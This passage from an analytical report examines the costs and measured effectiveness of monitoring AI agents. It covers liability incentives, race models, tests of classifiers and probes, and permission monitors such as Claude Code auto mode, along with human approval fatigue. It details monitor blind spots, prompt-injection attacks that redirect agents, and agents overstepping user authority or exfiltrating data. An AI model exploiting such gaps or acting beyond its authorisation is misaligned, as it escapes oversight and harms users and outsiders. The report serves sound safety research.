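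Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies when buyers can't judge quality. A seller of agents could offer to pay for harm that its monitor misses, which would cost careful sellers less than careless ones. Buyers could also test the monitor by attacking the agent themselves. But even a buyer who can judge quality perfectly will pay only for protection from its own losses, so solving the information problem does not remove the harm to others.

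A guarantee is also worth no more than the assets of the firm that gives it. Shavell calls a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm that a court holds it liable for. A firm with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has. In the monitoring example, a start-up with $20m spends $0.7m on monitoring, which leaves a 5% chance of a $500m incident. A start-up with $10m or less spends nothing. Higher damages wouldn't change what either firm spends.

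A firm's incentive to monitor depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care, so it can avoid liability by taking enough. Shavell shows that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose all $500m of damage falls on outsiders and the courts treat $3.9m of monitoring as enough. A firm with about $185m in assets would spend the full $3.9m under negligence but $2.9m under strict liability. However, negligence requires courts to tell good monitoring from bad, which buyers already find difficult.

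Insurance could supply the missing assets, but small firms have little reason to buy it. For the firm with $30,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe care and set premiums to match. If they can't, a fully insured firm has no reason to take any care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can also keep firms with few assets out of worthwhile activities. Monitoring may be easier to inspect than most kinds of care, because an insurer can ask for figures on monitoring coverage and send test attacks.

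Some harmful patterns, such as one forged passport tried at five banks, are visible only when firms' records are compared. Suppose that matching applications across 50 banks would cost $2m a year and save each bank $100,000. The total saving is $5m, but no bank would pay $2m to save $100,000, and each would rather let the others pay. Economists call this a public-good problem. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) makes a related argument about computer security. It says that breaches occur across firms in patterns that are hard to anticipate, and that firms may rationally invest too little because part of the damage falls on others. A developer, a monitoring company or an industry body could do the matching and charge each bank $40,000 if the banks agreed to share their records. The work would still be hard to sell if fraudsters gave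 up on all 50 banks once 40 had signed up, because the other ten would get the protection free.

### When competition reduces safety

Economists have mostly modelled competition over AI safety as a race to build a new system, not as a contest between firms that already sell one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest version. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team also has an enmity level *e*. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind if a rival wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

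If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the chance falls from 50% to zero. Competition creates no risk of disaster in this version when μ is at least *en*, which can happen because skill counts for much more than cutting corners, because there are few rivals, or because they don't much mind losing.

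Two of the model's results are less intuitive. The race is more dangerous when teams know more about skill levels. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's skill, 33% if each team knows its own and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

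The finding about knowledge depends on how the race is modelled. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other. According to Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a low risk of disaster sustains permanent racing, a high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy is harmful in this model but helpful in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, probably because Armstrong's teams choose once and never have to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

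These models describe AI development and fit runtime monitoring only loosely. A check that runs after the action doesn't delay anybody's next model, though building it takes engineers and computing power that the firm could use elsewhere. For a firm already selling agents, the equivalent of a high μ is a product much better than its rivals'. If monitoring adds between 1% and 5% to running costs, as in the cascades costed earlier, a firm with that kind of lead has little to gain from cutting it, but a firm selling nearly the same agent as its rivals might win a contract with a 5% saving.

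Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which firms would all be better off if they all took care but each gains by taking less. Suppose two sellers of agents earn $10m each if both monitor thoroughly and $6m each if both cut monitoring. If only one cuts, it earns $12m and the other earns $3m. Each does better by cutting, whatever the other does, so both end up with $6m. Now suppose that cutting monitoring costs a firm $2.5m in fines or lost business. A firm then does better by monitoring thoroughly if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the penalty is above $3m, it does better by monitoring thoroughly whatever the rival does.

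So a moderate penalty works only if firms trust each other, and it is hard to trust a rival whose monitoring outsiders cannot inspect. The paper states that it analyses pessimistic cases, and it gives two conditions under which competition need not reduce safety. One is that arriving first brings little advantage, as when later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The other is that firms already pay for the harm they cause. According to the paper, this is why drug companies compete to bring products to market without a general collapse in safety.

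Competition can raise spending on safety. In Tsoy's model, accidents cost the deployer money, so a deployer that prevents them has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Competing firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This result depends entirely on the assumption that deployers bear the cost of accidents. The model also excludes catastrophes and covers investment in safety training, though the reasoning should carry over to monitoring. Together, the models suggest that competition pushes firms to prevent the harms they pay for and to neglect other harms.

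A careful firm can't do much about this alone. Gan models three labs whose research speeds up as their models improve. In the model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all three. Gan's numbers come from a scenario and aren't estimates, and the model holds safety effort fixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often. The participants weren't companies, but a firm that is losing customers plausibly faces a similar temptation to cut monitoring.

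### Who bears the cost in the end

A firm that pays for monitoring can try to recover the money through higher prices. How much it recovers depends on whether its rivals have the same cost. Tsoy's equations give an answer for a market in which *N* firms sell similar products and each decides how much to produce. Let γ measure how alike the products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. When a cost that rises with output hits every firm equally, the share that ends up in prices is

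1 − 1/(2 + γ(*N* − 1)).

If all ten firms have the cost and γ = 0.9, they raise their prices by 90% of it. If only one firm has the cost, it can raise its price by just 17% of it, because customers would otherwise switch to its competitors.

In the left-hand column of the earlier cost table, monitoring costs about 4.8 cents for a run that costs a dollar. If all ten firms have to monitor, customers pay about 4.3 cents and each firm loses half a cent of margin. A firm that monitors alone recovers less than a cent from customers, loses four cents of margin, and also loses sales. Firms that would never monitor voluntarily might therefore accept a rule that requires every firm to monitor, as long as it also covers foreign competitors.

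A fixed cost, such as the salary of an engineer who maintains the logs, doesn't depend on how many runs the firm sells. In this model it therefore reduces profit and doesn't change prices, at least until some firms leave the market. When the buyer is a business, such as a bank, it passes on part of any price increase to its own customers, so most of the per-run cost of monitoring that every firm has to do would eventually reach consumers. The outsiders whom the monitoring protects would pay nothing, which seems fair, since without it they would bear the harm.

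### Predictions that evidence could check

1. Within a single firm, coverage will be higher and the miss rate lower for harms that the firm pays for than for harms to outsiders. Equally good monitoring of both, with no law requiring it, would count against the model.

2. Firms will first adopt, and keep longest, the monitoring that lets agents work without human approval. When prices fall, they will cut after-the-fact review of harm to outsiders before they cut anything that saves wages.

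3. Spending will rise when buyers become able to verify the quality of monitoring or when victims become able to recover damages. Higher damages will have the largest effect on firms with substantial assets and little effect on small ones, unless an insurer or a large customer inspects their monitoring.

4. Single deployers will rarely pay to look for patterns across firms. Developers, monitoring companies and jointly funded bodies will do most of this work, and where none of them has the records, victims or outside investigators will usually find the pattern first.

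## Controlled tests of automated monitors

In a controlled test, researchers run a monitor on examples already labelled as harmful or harmless and count its mistakes. Mistakes are hard to count in live traffic because nobody knows what the monitor missed. Developers and academics have tested three kinds of monitor this way: screens that check every exchange with a chatbot, model monitors that approve or block an agent's actions, and anomaly detectors. The best screens now add about 1% to the cost of running a model. Model monitors are also affordable but make far more mistakes. There is little published evidence on how well anomaly detection works for agents.

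### Screening for weapons questions

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are designed to stop a chatbot from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which used two language models as screens. One read the user's message, and the other read the answer as the chatbot wrote it. At every token, the second model estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could cut the answer off midway. Another model generated the classifiers' training examples from the "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content.

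With the screens, the chatbot refused over 95% of a set of new attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% without them. The screens added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million exchanges.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two screens with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question. This cost 50% more. People Anthropic invited to break the system found 2 serious flaws in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The rate fell by half, but with so few flaws, a gap that large would appear about one time in four even if the two designs were equally good.

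The team then built a cascade. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger classifier that costs three times as much per exchange. If the small classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units,

and the small classifier accounts for 1/1.3, or 77%, of it. Running the large classifier on everything would cost 3 units. Once a cascade is in place, the cheap stage is the one worth making cheaper. Halving the share of traffic that it escalates would save only 12% of the total, while halving its own cost would save 38%.

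In practice, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier. Most of that saving came from switching to a newer, more efficient large classifier, which cut the cost by a factor of 3, while the cascade itself cut it by a factor of 1.8.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. At each token, the probe takes the numbers **x** that the chatbot has computed internally and calculates

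*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*),

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not set off an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

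The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. In a month-long trial on live traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The plain cascade did slightly better on this measure, at 0.036%, but cost eight times as much.

Cunningham and colleagues list the final system's computing overhead as 3.5%, but this is a percentage of the older classifiers' compute, not the chatbot's. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to the chatbot's compute, the new system adds 0.035 × 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, then one of the company's most expensive models. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, since the large classifier uses the same amount of compute whatever model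 it protects.

Since a bank that rents a model can't see its internals, the cheapest kind of screen is available mainly to developers.

### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, theirs escalates a prompt to a language model only when the probe's score is neither clearly low nor clearly high. It lets prompts with clearly low scores through and flags those with clearly high scores.

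With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. In one setting, it sent 8% of prompts to Flash. The relative cost was lower than 8% either because the two figures describe different settings or because the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

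| Monitor used alone | False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Misses, short attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |

Monitors that did well on one kind of prompt didn't always do well on another. One probe raised false alarms on 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of very long ones, a problem that testing only on short prompts would have missed.

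To set the probes' thresholds and rank all the monitors, the researchers had to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. They counted one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts as equal to ten points of misses. Because harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, these weights still treat a single missed attack as far worse than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, one miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage the attack would do, mostly to people who are not Google's customers.

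### A model that approves an agent's actions

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Its auto mode gives most of these decisions to a model monitor, which originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check, as do any that the user's own narrow rules allow.
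2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. The monitor checks everything else, including commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the monitor looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Only this second decision can stop the action.

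The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the monitor to approve something it shouldn't, and removes tool results because they might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the monitor did worse. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the monitor missed less but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

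| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real cases | Misses, 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoned check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check removes 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the harmful actions that the quick check had caught in the real cases. The share of harmful actions missed in those cases rises from 6.6% to 17%, and (17 − 6.6)/(100 − 6.6) ≈ 0.11.

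The real cases are ones in which the agent went beyond what an Anthropic employee had asked for. A miss rate of 17% means that the monitor let through 9 of the 52. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% interval,

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

gives a range from 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, at 0.3% to 0.5%, because harmless actions are easy to collect.

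The synthetic cases were attempts to send confidential data out of the system. Their interval runs from 4% to 7%, so chance is unlikely to explain why the monitor did better on them. A likelier explanation is that they were clearer. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

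Even at an error rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms interrupt long runs. If they are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one. No reviewer has to look at these false alarms, however. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and tries another way, and the user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. In the earlier cost example, which used the same 0.4%, every false alarm cost $10 of a reviewer's time. Sending refusals back to the agent could remove most of that cost, provided that the agent doesn't find a worse route to the same result.

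### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 system-administration requests. Each request made the goal clear but left something open, such as which items to delete or how much of a shared system to touch. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority (95% interval: 74% to 87%).

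The published percentages imply that about 142 of the 253 actions went too far. Of these, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check, so even a perfect monitor would have missed 36% of the 142. The monitor checked the other 91 and let 64 (70%) through.

Of the actions it checked, the monitor stopped 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

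Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads differ, and this seems right. They deliberately collected the kind of case that Anthropic had already found its monitor handles worst. If one harmful action in ten resembled theirs, and auto mode missed 81% of these and 10% of the rest, it would miss about 17% overall. A firm's miss rate should be closer to 81% if its staff write vague instructions about shared systems, and might be below 17% if their instructions are precise.

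### Reading a command and seeing what it does

A monitor with good judgment can still make mistakes if it lacks information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. A file in each project determines what the command does, so it might delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another. A monitor that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

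Wu and colleagues tested approval systems on 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way to do the job would cause damage. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval system and in 14.8% with auto mode using an OpenAI model as the monitor. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. Both comparisons are rough because the two sets of runs used different agent software.

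Caper, a system tested by its own developers, runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and gives the monitor a short report of what changed. If the monitor approves the changes, Caper keeps them; otherwise it restores the earlier version. With Caper, only 6.7% of tasks ended in harm.

A second test shows more clearly why the report matters. It pairs each of 102 tasks that have a harmful hidden effect with a harmless twin that uses the same request and command. Without the report, the monitor blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The monitor cost 1.9 cents per task with the report and 1.7 cents without it, and typically took about three seconds per command either way. This is an unusually large improvement for such a small extra cost,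 although the people who measured it also built the system.

The method works only for actions that software can try out and undo. The bank's agent can't send a customer's credit file to a stranger as a test, for example, so the monitor needs other evidence about the likely effect of such actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company gave its monitor more information, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. On attacks written by Apollo Research, an outside testing firm, the monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic could not see some of these attacks, so it could not tune the monitor to the whole set. The attacks were synthetic, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. In a comparison with human testers, the same monitor blocked 89% of planted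 dangerous commands.

### Choosing between a trusted monitor and a stronger one

A trusted monitor is usually an older or smaller model, so it tends to be cheaper. Kramár and colleagues note that having a comparably capable model check every interaction could double the cost of a service. A firm can avoid much of this cost by having the monitor read less. Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode for its coding agent Codex, checks only actions that would leave a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.

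Stronger models are usually better monitors. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and at working out what the user wanted. Their reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking, stopped the agent in 90.3% of synthetic cases where it overreached, and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, found a much larger gap between models. They gave each monitor 1,215 access requests, along with the rules and facts needed to decide them, and took the right answers from the access-control software. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters decided 99.1% correctly. The 9-billion-parameter version got 69.4% right and approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, while the larger model approved only one. The larger model could also reason before answering and the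 smaller one could not, so size may not explain the whole gap.

A more expensive monitor isn't always better. In Google's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed almost twice as many short attacks as the cheaper Flash, though it raised fewer false alarms. A firm therefore has to test monitors on its own task rather than just buy the most expensive one.

When people review what a monitor flags, a cheaper monitor can easily cost more overall if it raises more false alarms. The firm in the earlier cost example spent $5,000 a day on model reading and $40,000 on human review. If a free monitor raised the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.45%, reviewers would get 500 more cases a day, and the extra $5,000 in review costs would cancel the saving.

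The test has to count lawful actions as well as harmful ones. Jing and colleagues asked the 9-billion-parameter model to give its decision as part of a structured review. In one run, no forbidden action got through, but the model often produced answers that the software couldn't read. The software blocked the action each time, so only 10 of 80 lawful actions went ahead. When the researchers forced the model to use the right format, 71 lawful actions succeeded and still no forbidden action got through, so a test that counted only harm would have given both runs the same score.

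A second monitor adds more protection when it misses different actions from the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and a firm blocks an action if either monitor flags it. Together they miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they always miss the same actions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely related than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe required almost no extra computation.

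But a second monitor adds its own false alarms. Jing and colleagues combined the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a specialised OpenAI model and required both to approve each request. The second model caught the first one's only wrong approval but also vetoed 171 lawful requests, which raised false denials from about 1% of lawful requests to 24%. The first monitor was nearly perfect, so the second had little left to catch. A second monitor might have been well worth adding to one that missed 17%.

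Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer is not a defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions, the main case for which researchers propose a trusted monitor. For ordinary mistakes and overreach, a monitor's skill and good information matter more than its age. On this evidence, the best arrangement is a probe or sandbox to reduce the volume of material for review, then a strong monitor whose role is separate from the agent's. An older model is worth adding only if a test on the same cases shows that it catches problems the stronger one misses.

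### Anomaly detection

A monitor can detect departures from the usual pattern with simple arithmetic, without judging whether an action is harmful. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) combines three standard methods.

The simplest is a baseline. Let *m*(*t*) be a measurement at time *t*, such as the share of applications that the bank's agent approves each day, and let μ and σ be its recent average and standard deviation. The *z*-score,

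*z*(*t*) = (*m*(*t*) − μ)/σ,

measures how unusual the latest value is. If the agent normally approves 70% of applications with a standard deviation of 4 points, a day at 84% has a *z*-score of 3.5 and deserves a look.

Normal activity changes over time, so a fixed limit eventually raises too many alarms or too few. An exponentially weighted moving average updates the baseline:

θ(*t*) = λ*S*(*t*) + (1 − λ)θ(*t* − 1),

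where *S*(*t*) is the latest score and λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the baseline follows it. The detector raises an alarm if *S*(*t*) is more than *k* standard deviations from θ(*t*).

Shukla uses λ = 0.25. Suppose the bank does too, with *k* = 2, and a faulty update raises the approval rate from 70% to 84%. On the first day, the baseline moves to 73.5%, and the alarm goes off because the gap of 10.5 points exceeds the limit of 8. On the second day, the baseline reaches 76.1%, the gap falls to 7.9 points, and the alarm stops, although the agent is still approving too many people. The bank can avoid this by also comparing each day with a fixed period that its staff have checked.

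A moving average considers one score at a time. The Mahalanobis distance looks for unusual combinations. If **S** is the list of current scores, **μ** their usual averages and Σ the matrix that records how they vary together, then

*D*² = (**S** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**S** − **μ**).

For two scores expressed as *z*-scores *a* and *b* with correlation ρ, this becomes

*D*² = (*a*² − 2ρ*ab* + *b*²)/(1 − ρ²).

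The bank might track the number of applications processed and identity checks made, which normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The limit for *D*² is 9.2, which a normal day would exceed only 1% of the time. On a busy day, both numbers are 1.5 standard deviations above average, and *D*² is 2.4. On another day, applications are 1.5 standard deviations above average and identity checks are 1.5 below. Neither number is unusual alone, but *D*² is 45, so the agent has probably been skipping checks.

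Shukla tested the combined method on simulated agents doing jobs such as drafting credit-risk memos, and injected faults into their records. When agents drifted from their goal, the combined method raised an alarm in 5.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits, and had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, compared with 4.5%. It added less than 3% to the cost of the work.

If the bank ran the detector once a minute, a false-alarm rate of 0.9% would mean 13 false alarms a day. Shukla's method needed a rate of 7.5%, or 108 a day, to catch 95% of the injected faults of all kinds. The paper also describes 8,400 events from a real office assistant, in which two people independently marked the anomalies, but it gives no separate error rates for them. The test shows that the method beats fixed limits on faults that its inventor designed, but not how well it works on a live agent.

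Anomaly detection also depends on the scale of the problem. A faulty update that affects a tenth of all applications will show up in the averages, but one credit file sent to the wrong person won't. The detector will also miss a harm that was there from the start. If the bank's agent has always turned away too many applicants from one district, the detector will treat this as normal.

### Narrow topics, rare harms and self-graded tests

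Each of these monitors covers a small part of what can go wrong. Anthropic's screens target help with weapons, and Google's target help with cyberattacks. A firm that wanted similar screens for 20 topics might pay little for the extra probes, but if each flagged a different 0.05% of traffic, the firm would refuse 1% of traffic in total. Some topics are also harder to screen than others, as the false alarms on harmless security questions suggest.

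The tests of agent monitors mostly concern damage to the user's own files, secrets and systems, which customers have a clear reason to pay to prevent. Almost all of the harm that weapons screens prevent would fall on outsiders, but Anthropic built them anyway. This supports the funding view, at least for a harm this extreme and a screen this cheap. None of these tests measured whether a monitor detects an agent that wrongly refuses someone a bank account.

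Better estimates of the miss rate would require many more real cases. To measure a 17% miss rate to within two percentage points, a developer would need about 1,350 harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the developer would have to review 13.5 million actions to find that many, which would cost $135m at $10 a review. Developers instead use cases that somebody noticed, as Anthropic did for its 52, or write synthetic ones. The real cases therefore exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the ones that a monitor would also find hardest to catch.

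Most of the favourable results also come from the people who built the monitor. Paying an outsider to run the test helps, but the developer still influences what the outsider tests. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks ten times each, using planted text to try to redirect the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no monitor. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to catch, so the result is very weak evidence about the monitor, though it is good evidence that the models resist these attacks.

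## How well people review AI actions

Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code asked users to approve most actions one by one. Anthropic compared the two arrangements and found that people did far worse than the software. Like most tests of human review, its experiment measured users approving their own agent's actions. Reviewing flagged cases, as the 95 reviewers in the earlier cost example do, is a different job that researchers have measured much less.

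### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment where they regularly had to allow or refuse actions at permission prompts. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything harmful. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

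| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

There were enough testers that chance matters little, and the 95% interval for their rate is 12% to 16%. The table also shows that a person would add little to the automated check. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with about 16 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands auto mode missed were probably less obvious, which made them harder for people too.

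Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

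Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result when it made auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so real users might review actions more carefully. The experiment also used plainly dangerous commands, which suited auto mode. When Ji and colleagues used vague instructions, the monitor couldn't tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Users have an advantage with vague instructions because they know what they meant, but Anthropic's experiment gave testers little chance to use that knowledge. It is strong evidence that people approve plainly dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about how they handle ambiguous requests. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had turned their agent against them.

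### What users do in ordinary work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove carelessness, since if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence of how they review. They may simply prefer another approach, but they have evidently read the plans they reject.

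Many users avoid the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

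People describe their own reviewing habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 21% said they approved by default and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention. One interviewee complained that agents save no time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

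Users who turn off approval prompts may still be monitoring the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when needed.

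The higher interruption rate is weak evidence that users are watching for harm. Users who approve every step can refuse one without interrupting, but with approval prompts turned off they have to interrupt to stop it, so some increase is almost inevitable. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were mostly trying to get the task done properly, which is closer to observability than to harm monitoring.

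*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on interviews with 17 developers, who rarely watched their agents live and took several shortcuts when they reviewed the results. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or trusted the agent when it used a programming language they didn't know. One still read and approved every line of serious work. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, and all were interviewed in July and August 2025, when they were giving agents fairly small tasks. Their shortcuts are reasonable for finding faults but poor for finding harm, because an agent that copies customer data to a public website can still pass every test.

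Anthropic also had a model regrade real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work.

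### What the reviewer can see

Even someone who reads an approval prompt carefully may be unable to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

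They gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
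| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined into one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better may have helped further, but the gap between the last two displays could be due to chance.

Better evidence takes longer to read. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the rates in the table still hold, replacing the short description with the joined-up statement would add 4.7 hours of reading per 1,000 requests and stop 0.31 more harmful actions. Stopping each additional harmful action would take about 15 more hours of reading and lead to about 190 more refusals of harmless requests. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers, but hardly for routine file edits.

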